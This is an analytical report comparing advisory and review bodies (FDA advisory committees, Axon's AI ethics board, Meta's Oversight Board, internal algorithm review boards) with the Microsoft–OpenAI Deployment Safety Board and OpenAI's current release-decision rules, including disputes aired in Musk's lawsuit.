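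*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covers 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which committees voted on drugs or medical devices. Most votes were about a first approval, and the rest were about new uses for an approved product or safety measures such as a stronger warning. The FDA went against the majority 22% of the time, usually in the more cautious direction. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that 62 FDA decisions were stricter than the committees' advice and 21 were more lenient.

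*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only drug committees, from 2010 to 2021. Of 409 meetings, 298 produced a clear vote that the researchers could compare with an FDA decision, and the decision matched the vote in 88% of those cases. For new drugs, they checked what the FDA had done a year after each vote and again in November 2022. The table shows how often the FDA followed each kind of vote. Its figures for the earlier study come from MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

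| Votes studied | FDA followed a favourable vote | FDA followed an unfavourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices, 2008–2015, within a year | 77% | 81% |
| New drugs, 2010–2021, after one year | 85% (127 of 149) | 88% (58 of 66) |
| New drugs, 2010–2021, by November 2022 | 97% (142 of 147) | 67% (40 of 60) |

The last row leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. A year after the vote, the FDA had followed unfavourable votes about as often as favourable ones, but by November 2022 it had approved a third of the drugs that committees had voted against. Many of those approvals came years after the vote, when the company may have had better evidence, so not all of them overruled the committee. Still, the FDA seldom asked its advisers to look at the new evidence. Six times, a committee that was asked again changed its vote from no to yes, and the FDA then approved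 the drug.

Among drugs that were eventually approved, the median time from an FDA advisory committee's vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. The committees cannot delay approval themselves, but the FDA can by asking the company for another study.

A drug's chance of FDA approval within a year was 85% after a favourable advisory committee vote and 12% after an unfavourable one. The committees' influence is probably a good deal smaller than this 73-point difference, because the FDA's staff see the same trials and would refuse many weak drugs without outside advice. Daval and colleagues accept that the advisers may persuade the agency, but also that they may just be good at predicting its decisions, or that the agency may arrange a meeting to favour the decision it wants.

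When an agency's decision matches its committee's advice, it can be hard to tell whether the advice made a difference. In July 2026 a committee voted 9–3 against deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and in November the FDA rejected it. The statistics count this as advice the agency followed. But BioSpace's *Capricor's regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* reports that the FDA had already rejected the therapy in 2025 and had argued before the committee met that the main trial missed its goals. A senior official had reportedly cancelled the committee meeting planned before the first rejection. The FDA may well have rejected the therapy again however the committee voted.

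The FDA is more likely to follow a united advisory committee than a divided one. Zhang and colleagues found that the agency disagreed with its advisers more often when the majority was smaller, whereas media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference. Officials may give more weight to united experts. But some drugs are easy cases, on which the experts and the agency would agree even if the committee never met.

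The committees had the least success when they wanted the FDA to restrict something already on sale. In the earlier study, the FDA went against 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, and in 12 of those 13 cases a year passed without the FDA taking a measure the committee wanted. Zhang pointed out in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees* (2019) that the agency tended not to take new action of any kind. Inaction keeps a new drug off the market but leaves an old one on sale without a new warning, so reluctance to act can look strict or lenient. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA agreed with its committees on safety much more often, in 23 of 26 cases, though they left out medical devices and often gave the FDA longer than a year to act. If the earlier result is right, reviewers who want a company to withdraw an AI model should expect more resistance than reviewers who want to hold one back.

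### Aducanumab

The FDA's most controversial decision against its advisers in recent years was to approve aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. On 6 November 2020, an advisory committee considered whether a single trial, EMERGE, could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, given the results of the other studies. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes, according to Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

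The members also complained about how the FDA had framed its questions. The briefing document combined the agency's material with Biogen's, and some members found it hard to tell which views were the FDA's own, according to *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020). Reviewers who receive one joint document start the discussion without an independent check on the company's case.

The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021, and three committee members resigned within three days (Buntz, 2021, *Three members of FDA advisory committee resign after aducanumab approval*). One of them, the neurologist David Knopman, did not "wish to be part of a sham process" (BioSpace, *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*). Another, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, so the best statistics on these committees come partly from someone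 who had been in a public dispute with the agency.

The vote and the resignations did not reverse the approval, but the FDA published a point-by-point response to the committee's concerns. It doesn't usually do this when it approves a drug against a negative vote, according to RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*. The nearly unanimous public vote seems to have led the FDA to give the kind of written reasons that a comply-or-explain rule would require, although the wider controversy alone may have prompted them.

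Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then limited its coverage of the drug, and Biogen gave up trying to sell it in 2022, according to epocrates' *Biogen discontinues Alzheimer disease drug Aduhelm* (2024). The FDA had granted an accelerated approval, which required Biogen to confirm the benefit in a further trial. Biogen ended that trial in early 2024, citing the time and money it would take and the likelihood of better treatments by the time it finished.

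This doesn't prove the committee right, because the confirmatory trial never reached a result. It also doesn't show that the vote influenced Medicare, which made its own decision. But public advice can reach people other than the final authority. Joseph Ross, one of Zhang's co-authors, made this point about a different drug in 2019, when he told MedCity News that if the evidence was too weak for the advisers, "you have to wonder if it's strong enough for the payers".

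### What changes when advisers vote

Because FDA advisory committees vote, outsiders can see how divided the experts were and whether the FDA overruled them. If the aducanumab committee had worked by consensus, its chair might have reported that members "expressed significant reservations", and the FDA could have said it had taken those reservations into account.

A vote also leaves out members' doubts and any option not on the ballot. Zhang told Brennan that her figures would miss members who expressed hesitation about their vote. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reports that Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes", which reduce a meeting to a single yes-or-no question. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that other FDA officials defended the votes for making a committee's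 deliberations clearer. The seven reviewers at the imaginary AI company could not have reached their compromise, a month with business customers only, by voting on whether to release the model, because somebody would have had to think of the compromise and put it to the vote.

Whoever writes the question therefore has a good deal of influence. In 2019, the FDA asked whether approval of the cancer drug selinexor should wait for the results of a larger trial. The committee voted 8–5 to wait, but the FDA approved the drug that July, relying partly on confidential early data from the unfinished trial.

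The agency can also avoid a vote by not holding a meeting. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Figures from the investment bank Jefferies, reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, show that the FDA went against three of only seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend in agreement, but the fall in meetings is clear. In September 2025 the head of the FDA's drug centre said of meetings on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed." McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the agency held none for nine months from July 2025 before resuming them.

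The high agreement rates therefore describe only the questions the FDA chose to ask its advisers about. Many of the advisers also join for only one meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. The FDA's later decision matched the majority view of temporary members 88% of the time and that of permanent members 81% of the time. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so it is not evidence that the agency fills its committees with people likely to agree with it.

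### Axon's ethics board

Unlike the FDA, Axon, the Taser maker, took advice on products it sells itself. By 2022 its AI Ethics Board, an outside group of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, had advised the company for about four years, and Axon had often listened. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting a tool for collecting social media data withdrawn. They had previously stayed on the board when Axon rejected some of their advice.

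In the spring of 2022, after more than a year of discussion, Axon's advisory board voted 8–4 against a small pilot program for a Taser-equipped drone. Police would have used the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The members understood that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot program would need.

On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, linked to live surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed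 Drones* (2023).

On 6 June nine members of Axon's board resigned. Axon paused the Taser drone project the same day (Balsamo 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). Schuett and colleagues give the board eleven members, but twelve had voted on the pilot a few weeks earlier.

The resignations were followed within hours by a pause that a formal vote and private pleading had failed to obtain. Publicity alone doesn't seem to explain it, because the board had already criticised the plan publicly the week before, and Smith had said he was pressing ahead. The resignations added pressure because Axon could no longer tell police forces and investors that an independent board was advising it on the ethics of its products. But others had opposed the plan too, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked both the board and the people who had protested on social media (EFF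 (2022) disclosed that one of its own staff had been a board member). Axon also gave up little by pausing, since Friedman noted that even on the company's best timeline the drone was a couple of years away.

Axon's retreat from the Taser drone did not last. In April 2023 the company said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" payloads, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. A spokesperson confirmed that Axon was still exploring the drone, though it had no product for sale. Axon replaced the board with a council led by one of its own executives. The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

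The members also gave up seeing Axon's plans early, which they had valued highly. They published a critical report in January 2023, but by then they were outsiders. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of facial recognition on Axon body cameras, using another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The old board had persuaded Axon to rule out this use. A surviving board might not have prevented the trial, but it could have objected.

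Timing probably explains much of the difference between the Axon and aducanumab cases. The three FDA advisers resigned after the agency had approved the drug, so giving way would have meant withdrawing a formal decision, whereas Axon only had to take back an announcement. A reviewer at an AI company who plans to resign over a release would therefore have a better chance of stopping it by resigning before launch, but can resign only once.

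### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched an Oversight Board in 2019. The board can make binding decisions to restore or take down individual posts, but it can only make recommendations about Meta's general policies.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations as of July 2026. Meta was bound by the board's orders on posts and had adopted roughly 75% of its recommendations in whole or in part.

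That 75% is the board's own count, and the board has an interest in looking influential. The count also combines full and partial adoption. If the board recommends that Meta rewrite a rule, translate it into more languages and publish enforcement figures, Meta could publish only the figures and still have adopted the recommendation in part. Some recommendations may also have asked for things Meta already planned to do. The figure makes it unlikely that Meta ignores the board completely, but it can't show how much Meta has changed because of the board.

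The two powers cover such different decisions that they shouldn't be compared only by how often Meta complies. Restoring one post has little effect on Meta, while a change of policy can affect everyone who uses its platforms. Meta gave up the final say on small questions but kept it on large ones. An AI company could likewise truthfully say it had a board with binding powers if its reviewers could bind it on, say, whether one suspicious customer keeps access to a model, even though the chief executive still decided whether to launch the model.

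Rulings on single posts may still help the board influence larger decisions, because each ruling gives it a concrete example of what a policy does, which is harder for a company to dismiss than a general complaint. But the board rules on posts that are already up or that Meta has removed. Reviewers who could rule on an AI model only after its release would be too late to prevent some of the harms they worry about, particularly if people could download the model.

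### Review boards inside other organisations

Axon and Meta both chose outsiders, whereas most reviewers of frontier models are employees. The closest comparison comes from *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024), which is based on interviews in the summer of 2023 with 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight said their organisation had a board to review algorithms.

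Three of the eight boards had no power to decide, including the only one at a technology company and the only one in government. The other five could stop a project. Both boards in finance approved projects by consensus. In health care, one board used a majority vote, one required unanimity and one left the decision to its co-chairs. So a board can decide by consensus and still have the power to stop a project, and some ordinary companies let a committee refuse an algorithm.

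Finance companies already had committees and procedures for checking statistical models, and the interviewees described algorithm review as an extension of them. Ten of the 17 named fit with existing governance as a condition of success, the most common answer. Many technology companies have no such tradition. Six interviewees mentioned support from leaders, and one said, roughly, that people care about what their boss cares about.

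The most common obstacle, mentioned by thirteen interviewees, was a conflict between responsible AI and profit. Seven said their organisations saw reviews as losing money because they slowed development. Six mentioned trouble enforcing responsibility, which was worst where the board couldn't make the final decision.

Hardly any interviewees could say whether their board worked. Some counted reviews or approvals, and one board in finance measured success by a lack of public failures, a standard that a board that approved everything could also meet if nothing went publicly wrong. The researchers deliberately recruited people who were likely to be active in responsible AI, and who may think well of review boards, and only three interviewees discussed using generative AI. Their accounts are more reliable evidence of what powers such boards can have than of what those powers achieve.

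### How far the lessons apply to AI releases

These advisers did best when the final authority could say no, or wait, without losing much. The FDA doesn't lose sales when it turns down a drug, and Axon had no drone to ship. Advisers did worse when they wanted to change something already on sale, or when the final authority didn't consult them. A frontier model close to launch is a hard case by this standard, because the company has already spent the money and waiting is expensive.

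Drug law also separates the company that wants to sell a product from the regulator that decides whether it can. Biogen wanted to sell aducanumab, the FDA decided whether it could, and Medicare later made its own decision about paying for it. An AI company's chief executive both wants to release a model and decides whether to, usually without needing anyone else's permission. An 88% agreement rate between an independent regulator and its advisers is therefore a poor guide to how often a chief executive would accept unwelcome advice about the company's own product.

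The FDA's drug advisers also debate and vote in public before the agency decides, and people who later think a decision was wrong can go back to the transcript, as the regulatory consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace. An AI company's reviewers usually meet in private, so an executive who overrules them doesn't have to explain going against a public vote. The reviewers could publish their opinion before the launch, but it might contain commercial secrets and instructions for defeating the safeguards.

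These bodies also had more time than the reviewers in the imaginary AI company, who had ten days. Axon's board discussed the drone for over a year. One interviewee in health care told Hadley and colleagues that full approval of an algorithm could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each, and one in finance put complex approvals at two weeks to a month. A drug may still be worth selling after a negative vote delays it by 700 days, but few frontier models would be worth launching after a wait that long. An AI company therefore has much more reason to resist even a request for further tests.

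The advisers who resigned over aducanumab and the Taser drone lost a part-time role but had careers elsewhere, many as professors. A company's own safety staff would lose their salary by resigning, and perhaps shares that are about to become very valuable. Their jobs may not be secure even if they stay. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired, because ordinary performance measures don't count the failures they prevent.

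## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly has the fullest public record of any review body for frontier models. The companies set up its processes in 2021, before any law or public commitment required them to. Three disputes about the board later became public, and at least two came up in sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The disputes were mainly about whether a model had to go to the board, whether it went there in time, and whether the board had approved what someone said it had. None was mainly about whether the board had misjudged a model.

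### What the two companies disclosed

Both companies described the board in submissions dated 26 October 2023 to the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft (2023) said the two had agreed on capability thresholds, which it did not give, and that a model above them needed a review before its first release or any "downstream deployment". Downstream deployment would include Microsoft building an OpenAI model into one of its own products.

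For each review, staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The documents covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and outside evaluations where the companies thought them appropriate. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then did its own second review, which tested the model inside the finished product, where engineers could add more safeguards.

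OpenAI (2023) added that the board dealt only with deployment and had no role in deciding whether to train a model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023, was the first model to qualify for review, well after the board's procedure was in place. According to Microsoft, the board had reviewed several frontier models by October 2023.

The two companies described the board's power differently. OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models", which sounds like required approval, the second-strongest power on the scale set out earlier. Microsoft described only a review. In their submissions, neither company named the board's members, explained how they reached a decision, or set out what would happen if they refused to approve a deployment.

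The board's power depended on those details. If both companies had seats and every member had to agree, either company could have held up the other's launches. If a senior executive could settle disagreements, the members had much less power. Neither company appears to have published these details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board decided by consensus, by vote or by leaving the decision to a chair.

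The joint board probably had only a small advantage over a company's internal reviewers. Some of its members presumably worked for the company that wasn't launching the product, but each company had a good deal to gain from the other's launches. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial that Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 and increased its claim on OpenAI's future revenue.

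### The test in India

The first dispute concerns Microsoft's deployment of a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about this in May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

The story first came out in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had used an early version of GPT-4, which the board had not reviewed beforehand. Campbell's testimony is consistent with that acknowledgment, and this episode is the best established of the three.

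GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review, so the rule failed the first time it applied. Nobody had shown the board's members the deployment, so they cannot have misjudged it. Either Microsoft's staff didn't think a limited test counted as a deployment, or they knew it did and went ahead, and the public record doesn't show which. The wording Microsoft gave the UK government about a year later refers to a "first release", which would seem to include a test on members of the public, but the rule may have been less clear in 2022.

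Campbell did not think the model in India posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could rely on others to follow.

One argument in Microsoft's favour is that small tests are among the better ways to find out what is wrong with a model. Microsoft lists gradual release among the measures it used to manage the risks of Bing's chatbot. Requiring a full review before every small trial could push a company towards fewer trials and larger launches. A sensible rule might let companies run small tests after giving reviewers a few days' notice.

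But that would be a rule with an exception, which is different from a product team deciding for itself that a test is harmless enough to skip the review. The reviewers are there to check the team's judgment of the risk. If the team is right, skipping the review does no harm, and everyone learns that skipping is fine. Campbell's argument about precedent seems right to this extent, whether or not the model in India was dangerous.

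The test also shows that an official description can be accurate and still omit important facts. When the two companies described the board to the UK government in October 2023, OpenAI wrote of "valuable lessons" from the GPT-4 review, and Microsoft cited GPT-4 as a model that had been through the process. Neither account of the board mentioned that some members of the public had used the model first, so a civil servant reading both would have had no reason to ask about it.

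### The features that Altman said were approved

The second dispute is about what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's own directors, who had the power to dismiss him.

The most specific account comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a biography of Altman. She reported that in the winter of 2022, OpenAI's directors were considering three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint safety board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

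This is reporting, which is weaker evidence than testimony that lawyers could challenge in court. Toner was also a witness at the trial (Fortune, 2026), but the figures of three and one come from Hagey. It is unclear whether the safety board had refused the other two features or hadn't got to them yet. If it had refused them, Altman told the directors the opposite of the truth, whereas if it hadn't got to them, he may have been describing a result he expected. Neither would be acceptable in a report to directors who were about to make a decision, but the first would be much worse.

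The episode is mildly encouraging about the safety board. The board had approved one feature but not the other two, so it apparently distinguished between them, or at least had not approved all three together. Refusing the other two would show that the board did not simply approve everything it reviewed, but it may not have reviewed them yet.

The reporting process failed because the safety board's conclusions reached the directors through the chief executive, who wanted to release the product. Toner corrected the account only because she asked for the paperwork, which a busier or more trusting director might not have done. Challenger's launch officials, who never heard the engineers' objections, were in a similar position. Sending the safety board's written decisions straight to the directors would have removed the problem with almost no extra work.

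The directors had learned of the India test by an even less reliable route. According to Hagey, an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting and brought up the test, which Altman had not mentioned in the meeting.

### GPT-4 Turbo

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. In a video deposition shown in court in May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

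Murati sent the model to the safety board anyway. In Hagey's earlier account, Murati had checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

Her testimony carries some weight because she gave it under penalty of perjury and was directly involved. However, she had raised concerns about Altman's management with the directors before they dismissed him, and she now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. In press reports on her testimony, Peters wrote that Altman had lied, while Futurism's *Under Oath* said he had told her something incorrect. The second claim is easier to establish, because Altman could have believed what he said if he had misunderstood a lawyer or taken a tentative remark for a decision.

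Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. That is hard to reconcile with Murati's having submitted it. Molo put this version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's team was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had been asked to assume Molo's claims, so his answer is not evidence that they are true. But Campbell made the same argument about India, and whether it is right does not depend on Molo's version of events.

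The board had already reviewed GPT-4. The dispute raised a question that did need an answer, which was whether a cheaper, somewhat better version of a reviewed model needs its own review. Under the European rule on changed texts, it would if it differed in substance. For an AI model, that could mean having a dangerous capability that the old version lacked, which is hard to know before someone tests it.

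A legal department can interpret an agreement between two companies, but it is not well placed to judge whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Having the person who wants the launch relay the department's answer is also a poor arrangement. If the safety board itself had decided in writing which models were exempt, Altman's statement would not have mattered much, because Murati could have asked to see the decision.

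The procedure worked in this case, and the model went to the board, because a senior executive doubted what Altman, the chief executive, had told her and was secure enough to act on her doubt. A product manager two levels down who heard the same thing from him would probably have skipped the review.

The timing is awkward for OpenAI. Eleven days before it announced GPT-4 Turbo, it told the UK government that the board approved deployments by either company. Murati's conversation with Altman must have happened before that announcement, so OpenAI may have been describing the rule to a government at about the time its two most senior people disagreed over whether it applied.

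### What the trial settled

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, sued in 2024. He accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the organisation's nonprofit mission. The safety board was a small part of the case. Musk's lawyers used it mainly as evidence that OpenAI had drifted from its mission and that Altman could not be trusted.

According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." This answers the general attack on his character but does not explain what he told Murati about the lawyers. Under questioning by OpenAI's attorneys, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. That may well be true, and it was a useful point against Musk, but it has no bearing on whether anyone bypassed the board.

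The case was decided on the statute of limitations because Musk had sued too late. The result therefore doesn't establish whether Altman told the truth about the approvals. Sworn evidence about the India test and GPT-4 Turbo is on the record, but the outcome did not depend on its accuracy.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The Verge (2026) reconstructed the dismissal from trial exhibits and described an alleged pattern of lying or omission, including about OpenAI's safety processes. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it.

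Altman returned within days of his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left. Dismissing a chief executive is a clumsy way to enforce a rule about submitting models for review. It is far too severe for one missed submission, so directors are likely to let the first few pass. By the time OpenAI's directors acted, they were objecting to Altman's honesty in general, and the safety board was only one of several examples.

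### When the reviewers don't see the model

The three episodes suggest that appointing better experts to the Deployment Safety Board or giving them more time would have done little to improve it, though companies tend to think of such changes first. The India test would still have gone ahead even if the board's reviewers had been excellent.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on submission. The chance that a board stops a dangerous model is the chance that it sees the model in time, multiplied by the chance that it stops a dangerous model it has seen:

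P(stopped) = P(submitted in time) × P(stopped | submitted in time)

Suppose a board would stop 90% of the dangerous models it reviews, but teams skip the review for models they consider harmless, and they mistake half of the dangerous models for harmless ones. The board then stops 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, of dangerous models. Perfect reviewers would raise this only to 50%, while reviewing every model with the existing members would raise it to 90%.

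The figures are invented, and real teams may be better than this at recognising a dangerous model. They may also be worse, since a team has no reason to submit a model whose dangers it hasn't noticed. The calculation would be the same for a board with a binding veto, because the board can't veto a release it hasn't heard about.

The board's reviews may have led to changes that never became public. Microsoft counted several models that had been through the process, but disputes become public when something goes wrong. An ordinary review in which the members asked for changes and got them would have left no trace in the newspapers or in Musk's lawsuit. The companies have published no minutes or list of decisions, and OpenAI cited "valuable lessons" from GPT-4 without saying what the reviewers had asked for. The public record is therefore good evidence of how models can bypass a review, but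 very poor evidence of what the reviews achieved when they took place.

### Whether the board still exists

OpenAI warned in October 2023 that the joint board's role might evolve. Two months later, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises its leadership on the same kind of risk. A committee of OpenAI's directors later gained the power to delay a release. Neither body has authority over what Microsoft does with a model, so they don't strictly replace a joint board, but they serve much of the same purpose for OpenAI's own launches.

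Microsoft's later publications also suggest this. In a passage on Microsoft's work with OpenAI, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) names OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's own Responsible AI Standard as the foundations for safely deploying the companies' "respective" technologies. It does not list the joint board, which Microsoft had presented to the UK government seven months earlier as a central part of how it handled frontier models. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes product teams taking their generative AI applications to experts within Microsoft before deployment, with more than 1,300 such cases in 2024.

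Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on a deployment to the company's executive officers or their delegates, who receive a recommendation along with the test results. Making a recommendation is a weaker power than the approval OpenAI had described for the joint board. However, the framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself, so the absence of a joint board from this part of it proves little.

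Neither company appears to have announced that the board has closed, and it could still meet under a private agreement. Its present status is unknown from the public evidence. The newspapers that covered the trial in 2026 were describing what the board had done, or failed to do, in 2022 and 2023.

Whether the joint board has lapsed matters most in a case like India, where one company gives the public access to the other's unreleased model. Under the February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Microsoft runs an initial screening for dangerous capabilities on models covered by certain frontier AI laws. It also screens another developer's model if Microsoft has retrained it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that a product team had changed only slightly might meet neither condition. Microsoft's general review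 of AI products would still apply, but without the joint board, the reviewers and the executives they advise would all work for Microsoft, the company that wanted to run the test.

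## Who makes release decisions in 2026

OpenAI's rules give three parties a role in releasing a model, all inside the organisation. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can intervene. Most of these rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, but no newer version seems to have appeared. In September the company was still using the April 2025 definition of the most dangerous level of hacking ability.

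### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The chief executive or a delegate, whom the framework calls "OpenAI Leadership", appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair. For each release the framework covers, the group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

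The group does not need consensus, or even a majority, because its chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG". In principle, the chair could recommend a release that every other member opposed. This prevents deadlock, and a sensible chair would want the members' support anyway. But leadership receives a single recommendation from someone it chose, and the framework does not require the chair to report how the members were divided.

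This resembles consultation on the scale of powers set out earlier, but it may be weaker. An authority with a duty to consult has to wait for the opinion, whereas OpenAI's leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". OpenAI says this means the group cannot "filibuster". The clause may only be meant to stop the group from blocking a release by never answering, which the European Parliament couldn't do either. But the wording is broader, and a chief executive who skipped the group altogether would not clearly have broken the rule.

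Under the framework, the group should also make any further steps it recommends "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible if a small fix would work as well as a large one. But reviewers who suspect a problem they can't yet describe have no targeted fix to propose. The obvious remedy is more time, which is about the most disruptive option.

The group cannot protect its own role either. It reviews proposed changes to the framework, but leadership decides on them, just as it decides on releases.

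Some of the rules make the group's advice harder to ignore. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. An executive who overrules the group therefore has to expect that colleagues may find out. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning, but it does not list the group's recommendation among the things it will publish. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often leadership follows the advice, a calculation researchers have made for the FDA.

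In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has the same title as Microsoft's framework. It explains how OpenAI complies with California's law on frontier models and the European Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said that its older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The section on responsibility mostly sets out which company answers to which regulator. OpenAI OpCo is responsible in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, where the Irish company's directors oversee the risks. The section does not explicitly give those directors the power to stop a release. It refers the reader back to the page in the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides about deployments.

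The newer framework may still matter because it contains a firmer commitment. If the risks that remain after safeguards exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced them enough. California law requires this framework, so the state could fine OpenAI for violating it. It also covers smaller disasters, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

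OpenAI itself decides what risk is acceptable, using what it calls a "holistic judgment". A regulator could probably show a violation if the company released a model that its own staff had rated unacceptably risky, but this would be much harder if leadership had disagreed with the rating.

### The board committee that can delay a release

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and has more power than the advisory group. When the board created it in May 2024, its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman was a member. Altman left the committee that September, and it gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, as Peters reported.

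A year later OpenAI needed the cooperation of two state attorneys general to restructure its business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the plan, under which a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of a new for-profit corporation. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said the deal gave it the right to control safety procedures and halt model releases, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

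The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described its powers more cautiously. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the committee can "request delays of model releases" until the company has put certain protections in place. He also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

It is unclear whether the committee can order a halt or only request one, which the company could refuse. The Preparedness Framework is consistent with either, since it lets the committee review decisions and demand reports but gives the full board the power to reverse decisions. Most likely, the committee asks for a delay and the chief executive agrees, knowing that the board could order one. That would be quite a strong form of delaying power, because the delay lasts until the company fixes the problem. It would be a binding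 veto only if the full board could not lift the delay, which is unclear from OpenAI's own descriptions.

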